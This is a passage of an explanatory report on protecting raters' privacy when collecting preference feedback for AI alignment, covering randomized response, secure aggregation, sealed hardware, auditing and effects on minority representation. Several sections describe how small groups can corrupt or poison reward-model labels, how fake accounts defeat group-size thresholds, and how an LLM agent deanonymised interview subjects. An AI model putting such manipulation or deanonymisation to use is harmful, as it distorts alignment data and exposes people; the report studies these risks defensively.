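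Wu and colleagues simulated 53 clients using summary comparisons from real raters. An AI judge preferred Gemma-2B's summaries to human-written ones 67% of the time before this training and 77% to 87% afterwards, depending on the selector. On general questions, the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 rose only from 2.4% to at most 4.6%. They compared their methods with other federated ones, so these figures don't show how much accuracy the company would lose by not pooling the labels.

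In their algorithm, the server receives each client's updated selector separately, without added noise. A company that wrote the abortion question could run the selector before and after Dana's update and see which answer it had moved towards. Secure aggregation would hide her update among the others, but the total would still need noise. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation on each device. Even the smallest selector had half a billion parameters, and the experiments ran on data-centre GPUs.

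Disagreement between people causes another problem. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that clients may give opposite labels to the same pair. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a single shared chatbot got worse as clients' preferences diverged. One of Wu and colleagues' methods groups people with similar preferences and trains a selector for each group. But this reveals each person's group to the server, including the information Dana wanted to hide if the groups divide over abortion.

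A company could instead train the whole reward model on secret-shared data, so that no server sees a prompt, an answer or a label. Adding secret-shared numbers is easy, but language models also use exponentials, divisions and comparisons, which require the servers to exchange many messages. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) calls the overhead of doing this directly prohibitive.

Training under secret sharing has since become faster. In *VeilTune*, Ma (2026) trained a small add-on to RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, entirely under secret sharing. Accuracy on four tasks was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training. On a film-review task, the method was 26 times faster than training all the parameters under secret sharing. Both methods are secure, so this figure doesn't measure how much slower either is than ordinary training. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters, while reward models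 often have billions. *PriFFT* (2025), another secret-sharing method, used models no larger than RoBERTa-large and trained only their final layers.

Sealed processors can handle models of about 40 billion parameters today. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% when training models of this size on eight sealed GPUs. The slowdown was only 1% to 3% when running a finished model, although poorly configured software raised it to between 30% and 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a similar slowdown of 4% to 8% when running models on an older Nvidia chip. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed.

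| Route to a reward model | What leaves the rater's device | Computing cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals for each pair | Two shares of one label | Almost none | Many people must judge the same pair |
| Last layer only | Two shares of about 2,000 numbers | Very low | Fixed features limit accuracy |
| Federated RLHF | An updated selector | High on each device | Server can study each update, unless it uses secure aggregation |
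| Training under secret sharing | Shares of the whole record | Very high | Tested only on small models |
| Training in sealed processors | The encrypted record | 10% to 13% slower | Side channels and physical attacks |

A company that writes its own prompts could use either of the first two routes with existing technology. For feedback from private chats, sealed processors are the most practical choice, as long as the training inside them also adds noise.

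### Comments and private prompts

Raters often explain their choices in writing. Dana might note, "Answer B reminded me of what the clinic told me in March." Software can't flip that sentence the way it flips a label, or meaningfully add it to other people's sentences.

Redaction is the usual protection. A program could remove the month and the word "clinic", but the comment might still reveal that Dana had considered an abortion. If the program removed that too, the developer would lose Dana's reason for preferring A. Redaction also has no equivalent of ε, so a company can't say how well redaction protects Dana against someone who already knows something about her.

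Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot, removes much more. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups below a minimum size, so analysts see descriptions of common topics instead of individual conversations. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that this protection is heuristic, because it relies on the model to leave out the right details and may change whenever the model changes.

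Fake accounts can defeat a minimum group size, as Cheu and colleagues point out in discussing their own system. Suppose the minimum were 50 people, and someone who could see the results suspected that Dana had asked about hiding a pregnancy from her husband. That person could send 49 similar messages from fake accounts and see whether the topic appeared. Differential privacy would prevent this by adding noise that hides whether the count was 49 or 50.

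Google Research's alternative, Urania, groups conversations and picks keywords for each group with differential privacy. A language model then writes the summaries from the keywords, without access to the conversations. This gives a formal privacy guarantee but loses more detail. From a summary, the developer might learn that many raters found an answer about abortion preachy, and could then change its instructions to the model. But if only one rater noticed that an answer gave a dangerous dose of a drug, her comment probably wouldn't appear in any summary, although it might be the most valuable one in the dataset.

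Developers can also replace private text with invented text that resembles it. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes Apple's version. Apple has a language model write many emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical descriptions of them to phones whose owners have agreed to share usage data. Each phone finds the invented email closest to a few of its owner's real ones and returns a noisy answer. Apple learns which invented emails the phones choose most often and can use them to test or train features such as email summaries. The article gives no ε, and the method can find only topics that resemble something the model has already written.

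Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, applied a similar idea to preference training. A server writes several texts for each prompt, and each device scores them by how closely they resemble its owner's writing. Secure aggregation adds up the scores, with noise. For each prompt, the server treats a high-scoring text as preferred to a lower-scoring one and trains on the pair with DPO. On biology paper abstracts at ε = 1, this closed 68% of the gap in next-word prediction between fully private and non-private training, compared with 10% for private federated learning.

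These scores measure resemblance, but the servers would add up human ratings in the same way. A developer could first generate invented prompts that resemble what users ask about, then pay raters to judge answers to them. The users' messages would never leave their phones, and the raters would label text that no user had written. However, the raters might misjudge what users wanted. For example, a woman who is nine weeks pregnant and afraid of her husband may prefer a different answer from the one a stranger would choose for her.

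A developer that needs the real text can process it in sealed hardware, but the practical limits are tighter than the GPU measurements suggest. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reported in June that Google's production system still ran only on ordinary processors, with batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Speed and memory made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. Google plans to move the work to sealed GPUs and its own AI chips.

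### Whether developers use these systems for alignment

A limited search up to December 5, 2026, found no AI developer that had disclosed using secure aggregation, sealed processing or differential privacy to collect preference labels or other alignment feedback. A company might use these methods without announcing it, but would lose much of the benefit because raters can't be reassured by protection they don't know about.

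Google comes closest. Lagzdin and Ramage say a language model inside the sealed processor can rate Recorder's summaries, and developers can use the results to fine-tune the model on the phone. But the ratings come from another model, not from the person who made the recording. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on users' interactions.

Microsoft has gone further in training on private text with its SwiftKey keyboard. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules had limited SwiftKey's developers to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and that differential privacy let them train on newer data. But a keyboard model learns which word people type next, which is simpler than learning which answer they think is right.

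Most research on private alignment also keeps the collector. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey from November, classifies Cho and Sun's method as one that relies on a trusted trainer who reads the raw records. Their training could run in a sealed processor with the same mathematics, and Dana would then have to trust the chip maker and the data centre operator instead of her employer's promise.

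## Auditing and quality control when labels are hidden

A company that can see every label next to the rater's name can measure how often raters agree, remove people who click without reading, and find the labels that caused a fault in the finished model. It can also delete a rater's labels on request and show the data to outside reviewers. Privacy protection takes away some of these abilities. Strong local noise does the most damage, because it also lets a few dishonest raters shift the result much further than they could by giving false labels.

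### What a feedback team can still do

The next table assumes that the company wrote the prompts and answers, so only the labels need protection.

| Task | Local noise | Central noise | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure agreement between raters | On average, with many labels | Yes | Yes, from the totals for each pair |
| Remove careless or automated raters | Only with many labels from each | Yes, but the removal can weaken the guarantee | Not from the totals |
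| Trace a fault in the model to its data | To the pair of answers, but not to anyone's true choice | Yes | To the pair of answers |
| Delete one person's labels | Yes, if her name is attached | Yes | Not once the servers have discarded their shares |
| Show the data to outsiders | Yes, every randomized label | Only noisy results | Only totals, with noise |

With local noise, the company can learn about averages but not about individuals. If each label stays true with probability p, the recorded labels of two raters agree less often than their true choices do:

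recorded agreement = 1/2 + (true agreement − 1/2) × (2p − 1)²

Two raters who truly agree on 80% of pairs will appear to agree on 56% at ε = 1 and on 52% at ε = 0.5, because some of their labels are randomly flipped for privacy. Over a large project, the company can recover the true 80%. But if it compares one rater's 200 labels with another's at ε = 1, its estimate of their agreement has a typical error of 16 points, so the estimate is a poor basis for dismissing a rater.

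Totals from secure aggregation avoid this problem. If 700 of 1,000 raters chose A, two raters picked at random agree 58% of the time. But the totals don't show who disagreed.

In the central model, the company's staff can run all the usual checks, but acting on the results can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose the company drops all labels from any rater who agrees with other raters less than 60% of the time. If Dana gave 200 labels, changing one could take her below 60% and remove them all, which would change the model far more than a guarantee for one label allows. The company has to include this rule in its privacy calculation, or judge raters only on test questions that reveal nothing sensitive.

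If the chatbot starts to give wrong medical advice about abortion, the company can still find the pairs of answers whose ratings rewarded that advice, because the company wrote the answers. Local noise or secure aggregation prevents it from finding out which raters chose the wrong answer, or whether they did so on purpose, but it can pay new raters to judge the same pairs again.

A rater's label is hardest to delete under secure aggregation, because nobody can subtract it from the total once the servers have discarded their shares of it. With local noise, the company can publish every randomized label without further loss of privacy, which makes this method the easiest for outsiders to review.

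### How a few raters can shift an estimate

Suppose again that 30% of raters prefer answer A, and that 1% of raters want the company to believe support for A is higher. If that 1% click on A and the software flips their labels as usual, they raise the estimate by about 0.7 points rather than a full point, because 30% of an average group of raters would have chosen A anyway. If everyone in the 1% really prefers B, the estimate rises by one point.

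They can do more if they control their own browsers and send A without the flip. Debiasing divides by 2p − 1, so it magnifies their reports along with everyone else's. The recorded share for A rises by 1% of the gap between its usual value, q, and 100%, and the estimate rises by

0.01 × (1 − q)/(2p − 1)

The last column of the next table gives the share of raters who would have to do this to raise the estimate from 30% to 50%.

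| ε | Rise if 1% lie but the flip is honest | Rise if 1% skip the flip | Share needed to reach 50% by skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 points | 10.2 points | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 points | 2.2 points | 9% |
| 1 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points | 16% |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 28% |

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) prove in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every local method in which people send their reports without further exchanges with the collector. Local privacy makes an honest report almost independent of the person's opinion, so the collector has to treat a small change in the reports as a large change in opinion. A small group of attackers can produce that small change. If m of n people send chosen reports, they can shift the estimate by roughly m/(εn), compared with m/n if they only lie about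 their opinions.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman also prove that the collector can't tell a manipulated result from an honest one in a population with different views. For a question with two answers, attackers can shift the result by more than the ordinary noise once there are more than about √n of them among n raters. That is 100 of 10,000 raters (1%), or 1,000 of a million (0.1%). Hiring more raters reduces the noise but not the effect of a fixed share of attackers. When the collector estimates how often people pick each of many options, the possible shift also grows with the square root of the number of options.

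### Corruption before and after the flip

The same difference appears when a company trains a model. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change a fixed fraction of the labels. They assume linear rewards, or the equivalent for DPO. If the attacker changes labels after the flip instead of before it, their bound on the resulting error is larger by a factor of

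(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This is again 1/(2p − 1), which equals 2.2 at ε = 1, 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. More data doesn't reduce this part of the error.

These are upper bounds, and Zhou, Wu and Orabona only conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) give stronger evidence in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They prove sharper bounds that contain the same factor, for a wider range of models, and show that these bounds match known lower bounds for simpler problems, except for a term for data coverage. So corruption after the flip is harder to withstand, whatever training method the company uses.

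In a small experiment, Zhou, Wu and Orabona also used GPT-4o to write 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer. The choice between the two answers represented a private preference. They corrupted 10% of the labels, trained GPT2-large with a debiased form of DPO, and had another model compare GPT2-large's answers from before and after this training.

| ε | Win rate, corruption before the flip | Win rate, corruption after the flip |
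|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 58.6% |

The results varied by about five points between runs at ε = 1, so that difference could be chance. At ε = 0.5, the difference was larger and the results varied by less than three points, which fits the theory better.

### Training that resists false labels

A company can also change the training loss so that false labels do less harm. In ordinary DPO, the loss from a label that contradicts the model grows without limit as the model becomes more confident. If the model gives A a 99.9% chance of being preferred and the recorded label is B, the loss is 6.9. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which can't exceed 1. It also uses a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model.

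To correct for randomized response, they write a recorded A as 1 and a recorded B as −1, and multiply it by the factor (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), here called c. The loss for one label is then

[2P(A) − 1 − c × label]²

This loss is still bounded, but its maximum is about 10 at ε = 1 and about 440 at ε = 0.1. The privacy correction therefore restores much of the influence that the squared loss removed from each false report.

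The first analysis of Square χPO bounded the error from corruption by the square root of the share of corrupted labels. Weng and colleagues reduce this to the share itself, so if 1% of labels are false, the relevant term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, before other factors. They also compared the squared loss with two forms of log loss on the same financial data at ε = 0.5, and all the win rates were between about 64% and 66%. Those runs tested privacy without deliberate corruption, so they show that the squared loss performs about as well as log loss, but not that it stops an attack.

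Zhou, Wu and colleagues prove that in the central model, the errors from privacy and corruption only add together, because attackers can't tamper with the data after the noise is added. But their algorithm for this case has to sample from all possible models, which is too slow to use in practice.

Both kinds of guarantee concern average performance over all prompts. Suppose 2% of the prompts are about abortion and attackers put all their false labels on those prompts. If 1% of all labels are false, half of the labels on abortion are false, and the chatbot could learn the wrong preference on that subject while its average score hardly changes. A company that expects organised campaigns should therefore check contested subjects separately.

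### Keeping false reports out

Preventing people from skipping the flip is more effective than detecting it afterward. A zero-knowledge proof lets a device prove that it followed a rule without revealing the data it used. Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen (2024), in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity*, use one to show that a device randomized its answer correctly. The server contributes to the random draw, so the device can't choose the outcome. Each proof took the device less than two seconds to produce and the server five to seven milliseconds to check.

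Their method also prevents lying about the input, but only if a trusted component signs the raw data. A smart meter can sign a reading of electricity use, and a phone's operating system can sign its location, but no component can sign what Dana thinks about abortion. For preference labels, such proofs can enforce an honest flip, which cuts the shift at ε = 0.1 from 10.2 points to 0.7, but attackers can still click an answer they don't prefer.

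Secure aggregation needs proofs because no server sees the individual labels. Without them, a rater who submits 100 instead of 1 could raise the estimated share among 1,000 raters by about ten points undetected. Prio's validity checks prevent this, so attackers are limited to submitting false but valid labels, as they are when the company can read every label. This limit can still hold when a secure total is combined with randomized response. In the exposure alert system, flips were so rare that an attacker would have gained almost nothing by skipping them. This is a strong reason to prefer secure totals to heavy local noise, and Cheu, Smith and Ullman likewise recommend cryptographic methods that imitate the central model.

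Proofs don't stop one person from submitting many valid reports. To prevent this, a company needs credentials that limit how often each person can take part without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that governments or other trusted institutions issue credentials that let people show they are not AI systems. These would suit public feedback, since anyone can create chatbot accounts. For hired raters, the company could check Dana's identity once and issue her anonymous tokens to submit with her labels.

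According to an IETF draft, single-use tokens of this kind are already widely used, including with the draft standard for splitting answers between servers. Dana would need 200 tokens for 200 labels. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a single credential that she could use a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the uses. But the working group abandoned the design on July 22, 2026, according to the record of the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). It had found no attractive version that would keep the uses unlinkable against quantum computers. That matters for sensitive labels because someone could store the records now and link them years later.

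If nobody can link a rater's labels to each other, nobody can pool them to infer her views, but the company also can't remove the rest of her work after it finds one bad label. A credential doesn't show who is using it, so a rater could lend or sell it.

Test questions with known answers can catch careless raters. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of them right and a random clicker gets 50%. To tell them apart with about a 5% chance of error either way, the company needs roughly ten test questions if no noise is added to the answers, 60 at ε = 1 and 220 at ε = 0.5. It could collect the test answers without noise, since choosing between a correct and an incorrect sum reveals no opinion. Dana would see the same screen for every question, so she couldn't save her effort for the tests, but someone who inspects the software could tell which questions are tests. The company should publish the list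 of test questions afterwards, because otherwise it could mark the abortion question as a test and collect Dana's true answer.

A sealed processor could make more detailed checks by running an approved program on the true labels and releasing only the result. The program could, for example, look for groups of accounts that always vote together. Its output would need protection too, because naming Dana as an outlier on abortion would reveal roughly what she chose. A noisy count of suspicious accounts would be safer, but the company wouldn't know whom to remove. Staff also couldn't look through the labels for problems that nobody had thought to write a check for.

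### Checking the company

Raters also need ways to check the company. Dana could test the flip in her browser by clicking A 100 times in a practice question. At ε = 1 about 27 of the labels should flip, and at ε = 2 only about 12, so she would probably notice if the company had weakened the protection. She wouldn't notice if the software behaved differently during practice or stored her original clicks. Public code would let experts look for either problem, if they could confirm that her browser was running the same code.

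Honest companies can also break their privacy guarantees by mistake. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantees. Their method runs a program on two datasets that differ in one person's data, replaying the random outputs from the first run in the second. Any step that is supposed to use only those outputs should then behave identically. If it doesn't, private data has reached it by another route. The method also measures how much one person's data changes the input to each noise-adding step. If the programmer assumed a change of at most 1 and the real change is 3, the noise is only a third as large as it should be.

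This method requires access to the code. Without it, an auditor can attack the output and derive a lower bound on ε, as with the attacks on preference pairs. Suppose a company claims ε = 1, and an attack correctly flags 20% of the people in the training data but wrongly flags only 2% of those outside it. The ratio of these rates is 10, but ε = 1 allows at most 2.72, apart from the small allowance δ. The claim is false, and the true ε is at least 2.3. A failed attack would not confirm the claim. Cebere and colleagues add that such audits need too many runs to be practical for complex systems and don't show where the fault is. For a large chatbot, each run could mean training the model again.

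Statistical tests are even less useful against deliberate tampering. In *VDDP*, Sun and He (2025) cite their own 2026 work, which found that someone could insert a backdoor into a differential privacy library and weaken its protection by any amount without outsiders being able to detect it. They also warn that servers can choose false noise, or coordinate their noise, and blame any odd result on chance.

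Verifiable differential privacy addresses this by requiring the company to prove that it followed the procedure. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists what users need to confirm: the distribution of the noise, the limit on one person's effect, and the total ε. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a method for counts that works with systems such as Prio, so a company could use it for the totals on each pair of answers. Slow proofs used to be a serious obstacle. Sun and He report that an earlier method took more than 30 minutes for a single number at ε = 0.001. Their own method is between 50 and about four million times faster, with the largest gains at small ε.

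Proofs for training a model are much harder. Bontekoe and colleagues note that a proof for DP-SGD is enormous and needs heavy communication. A sealed processor's signed record of the program it ran is more practical, but it requires trusting the hardware. Neither approach detects a mistake in the procedure. As Cebere and colleagues point out, a zero-knowledge proof shows that the company ran the intended algorithm, but not that the algorithm provides the claimed privacy. A company therefore needs both an audit of the design and a proof that it used that design.

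### What the law requires companies to document

European law requires a company to document its data processing even when the labels are hidden. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. A company that processes such data on a large scale must assess the risks beforehand, keep records of its purposes and who receives the data, and be able to show that it complies. A randomized label under Dana's name probably still counts as personal data, especially at a high ε.

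The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases. For high-risk systems, the Act also covers labelling and annotation. A company could meet much of this without readable labels by recording the flip rate, the total ε for each person, the number of raters, their results on test questions and the rules for removing data. Examining the labels for bias would be harder without information about who gave them.

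The GDPR also lets people ask a company to delete or correct their data. If a company can show that it can't identify Dana in its records, these rights generally don't apply unless she provides information that identifies her. So she might have to give up her anonymity to have her label deleted.

Even when Dana's name is on the record, she may not be able to correct it privately. If she chose A and the company recorded B, she could argue that the record is inaccurate, but correcting it would reveal her true choice. The company can reduce this problem by explicitly storing the label as the output of a random procedure, along with the flip rate, instead of as Dana's opinion.

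## Effects on how well the feedback represents people

Privacy protection may make feedback more representative by bringing in people who would otherwise stay away for fear of exposure. But it also adds noise to the labels, which obscures the views of small groups more than those of large ones. A developer can calculate the loss from noise in advance, but there is much less evidence about the gain in participation.

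### Noise in a group of 1,000

Suppose 50,000 raters each judge the two abortion answers once, and 1,000 of them (2%) belong to a religious minority. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the share who prefer answer A when opinion is almost evenly split. The last column shows the chance that the company would misidentify the minority's preferred answer if the minority split 55 to 45.

| | Margin for everyone | Margin for the minority | Chance of picking the wrong favourite |
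|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.4 points | 3.1 points | Under 0.1% |
| ε = 1 | 0.9 points | 6.7 points | 7% |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.8 points | 12.7 points | 22% |

Noise multiplies both margins of error by the same factor, which is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 4.1 at ε = 0.5. The minority is worse off because its margin was larger to begin with, and a company that checks only the overall result would not notice the problem.

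*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of the same form. For a group that makes up a share p of n records, the unfairness that privacy causes is at least of order 1/(ε√(np)), so the bound for a group of 2% is about seven times the bound for the whole dataset. This bound fits the local model. In the central model, noise at ε = 1 barely affects a published share, even for a group of 1,000, but training a model privately can harm small groups much more.

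### Unequal losses in private training

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, it recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.2, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

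A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s. Early in training, the gradients for the 8s were about four times as long as those for the other digits, so clipping removed more of what the network could learn from them. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw the same pattern when they trained a model to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. They added artificial clues to most of the tweets to make the task easier, but private training still reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets.

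A short calculation suggests that clipping could also exaggerate a majority's preference in a reward model. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A, and the model gives A an 80% chance of winning. If the features of the pair have length 1, each label for A has a gradient of length 0.2, and each label for B has one of length 0.8. Because four times as many raters prefer A, the gradients cancel out and the model stays at 80%. If the developer clips gradients at 0.4, the gradient of each label for B is initially halved, and the model settles at 90%. With a limit of 0.2, it settles at 95%, and collecting more labels would not correct either error.

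The developer can avoid the problem by setting the limit above the longest possible gradient, but a higher limit requires more noise. This is practical when feature length is capped, as in Cho and Sun's method. Debiased randomized response also avoids the problem, because its updates point in the right direction on average.

Later studies of DP-SGD show that small groups don't always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found a severe loss for an underrepresented class of images, but on two other datasets the minority was not always the group that lost accuracy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested six datasets at ε = 5 and found that private training widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Other researchers had suggested that developers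 could prevent this by choosing settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training. In the 2025 tests, doing so always improved overall accuracy but fully removed the extra gap on only one dataset. Trying many settings on private data also leaks some information about it.

A group's size only partly explains how much private training harms it. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three sources of unequal harm: imbalance in the data, clipping, and differences in how strong each group's distinguishing features are. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) likewise found that a group's share of the data did not fully explain how much private image generators degraded its images. A developer therefore can't predict from group sizes alone which raters' preferences a private reward model will learn badly. None of these experiments used preference labels.

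The people most harmed by privacy noise may also be those who most need its protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups in its datasets were the most exposed to membership inference.

### Learning the preferences of several groups

A single reward model gives a group of 2% little influence even without noise, because it averages everyone's labels. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to respect the preferences of several groups at once, and some researchers have combined it with federated learning so that the labels stay where they are. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) examines a design in which a server sends the chatbot's answers to every group, and each group scores them with its own small model and returns only the scores. *APPA* (2026) uses such scores to give more weight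 to groups that the chatbot has served badly so far.

The scores can still reveal a group's views to the server, as can the selectors in Wu and colleagues' federated method. In a group of three, that comes close to revealing each member's views. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) learns personalised reward models. Its method did better on Anthropic-HH than a single shared reward model, but it had to work around how little data each participant has.

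Another approach finds groups from the labels. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) clusters labels that point in similar directions, under differential privacy, and generates artificial preference data from the clusters. It uses public prompts so that the full privacy budget, ε, can go towards the preferences. People don't have to state their religion, but the company can't tell whether a cluster matches a real community, and noise could hide a small one.

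*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, the most relevant test on opinion data, trained a model to reproduce the spread of opinion that surveys had found in different countries. Randomized response kept about 40% of the improvement from training without privacy at ε = 1, and nearly all of it at ε = 5. The paper does not report separate results for each country or for minorities within a country. Its main experiment reduced each question's answers to their median, which a group of 2% can hardly move, so this step removed most minority opinion before any noise was added.

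Strong privacy also made the model's answers more varied. With weak protection, the model's most likely option had an average probability of 75%, compared with a target of 58%. With strong protection, the average fell below 51%. This does not necessarily mean that minorities were better represented, because random labels would spread a model's answers out even if no minority held the extra opinions.

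The paper also showed that an attacker could often use a model trained without privacy protections to tell which region a set of answers came from. Differential privacy for individuals does not prevent this kind of exposure. If a model accurately reflects that most members of a religious minority oppose abortion, an employer can hold that against Dana whether or not she gave a label.

### What PRISM and DICES collected

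To check whether raters represent the public, a company has to know their religion, ethnicity or sexuality. This information is sensitive and makes a rater easier to identify. Two public datasets show how useful this information is and how hard it is to protect.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. The researchers encouraged them to raise controversial subjects, and abortion was among the common topics. They also asked participants about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status and country, and invited them to describe their values in their own words.

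The traits revealed differences that an average would have hidden. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for the whole United States. An all-white group's choice suited the population on average at least as well as a representative group's choice, but it suited non-white people less well.

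For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had diverse groups of people judge whether chatbot conversations were safe. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Among the remaining raters, 70% of the 23 who were Black called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 who were white.

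Randomized response at ε = 1 would have hidden this difference, because it would have raised the margin of error on the 34-point gap from about 27 points to about 60. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so other gaps may be smaller and even harder to detect. They also found that race and gender often mattered in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Studying such combinations divides the raters into still smaller groups.

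| | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive traits requested | Religion, ethnicity, gender | Race, gender, transgender status, sexual orientation, disability |
| Traits in the public data | Nearly all, with self-descriptions | Gender, race, age group and, in one part, country |
| Link between traits and ratings | Pseudonymous ID | Rater ID |
| Small groups | 31 Muslim participants | 10 Indigenous raters |
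| People who withheld ethnicity or race | 86 of 1,500 | 44 of 252 |

Aroyo and colleagues reduced the risk by publishing fewer traits than they collected, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether gay or disabled raters judged safety differently. Kirk and colleagues published much more, but they searched the text for personal information, let participants withdraw their data within 14 days, and prohibited dataset users from identifying anyone. They acknowledge that some risk remains. For example, only ten participants were born in Slovenia, so someone who knew that a Slovenian colleague had taken part would have few profiles to read.

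Unusual combinations of traits make people especially easy to identify. *RAT-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old female chief executive, who is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. AI agents have also made identifying people cheap. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. In 24 of the interviews, the scientists mentioned published work, and an agent with web search linked six of those interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was a courtesy.

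Li checked the matches by hand but had no list of true identities to compare them with. *AgentDoxx* (2026), which also examined real interviews from Anthropic, treats its matches as uncertain too. A scientist's description of a paper is easier to search for than most people's remarks about abortion. Still, PRISM's ban on identifying people depends on people obeying it, and breaking it has become much easier since 2024.

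Dana's device could randomize her religion as well as her label, but this works very badly for small groups. At ε = 1, 731 of the 1,000 minority members would be recorded as members, along with about 13,200 of the 49,000 other raters. Only one in 19 recorded members would belong to the minority. The company could correct for these errors on average, but the margin of error for the minority's opinion would grow from 7 points to about 46.

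### Who takes part

More participants alone would rarely make up for the noise. At ε = 1, the company would need about 4,700 minority raters instead of 1,000 to get back to a margin of 3.1 points. A change in who takes part could matter more. Suppose half of the minority prefers A, but those who do are more afraid of exposure and often decline, so only 40% of minority participants prefer A. Without protection, the estimate would then be about ten points too low.

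At ε = 1, 1,000 labels collected with randomized response give a more accurate estimate than 1,000 collected without it if the method removes more than about three percentage points of bias. At ε = 0.5, it has to remove more than about six points.

Neither PRISM nor DICES shows whether privacy would have this effect, because neither compared different promises of protection. The people who withheld their ethnicity or race had still agreed to take part, and they may have withheld it for reasons other than fear. In the part of DICES that recruited people by race, every remaining rater's race is known. Such a quota may exclude people who refuse to state the trait, who would then not appear as missing data.

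Surveys also provide little evidence on whether privacy protections affect who participates. In the Mississippi study, fewer people left the question unanswered under randomized response than under direct questioning, but everyone in the study had already agreed to be interviewed. Experiments on explaining differential privacy mostly measured whether people said they would share their data. A developer could measure participation directly by inviting members of a survey panel who had already stated their religion, randomly varying the privacy protection promised in the invitation, and comparing who accepted.

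### Ways to recover a small group's views

The simplest remedy is to oversample small groups, so that they make up a larger share of the raters than of the population. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) develops sampling plans that keep each group's error within limits at the lowest cost. But a rating platform may not have 4,700 members of a small religious group, and if the company asks the same 1,000 people for more labels, each of them loses privacy. The company also has to ask people about their religion before it can recruit them.

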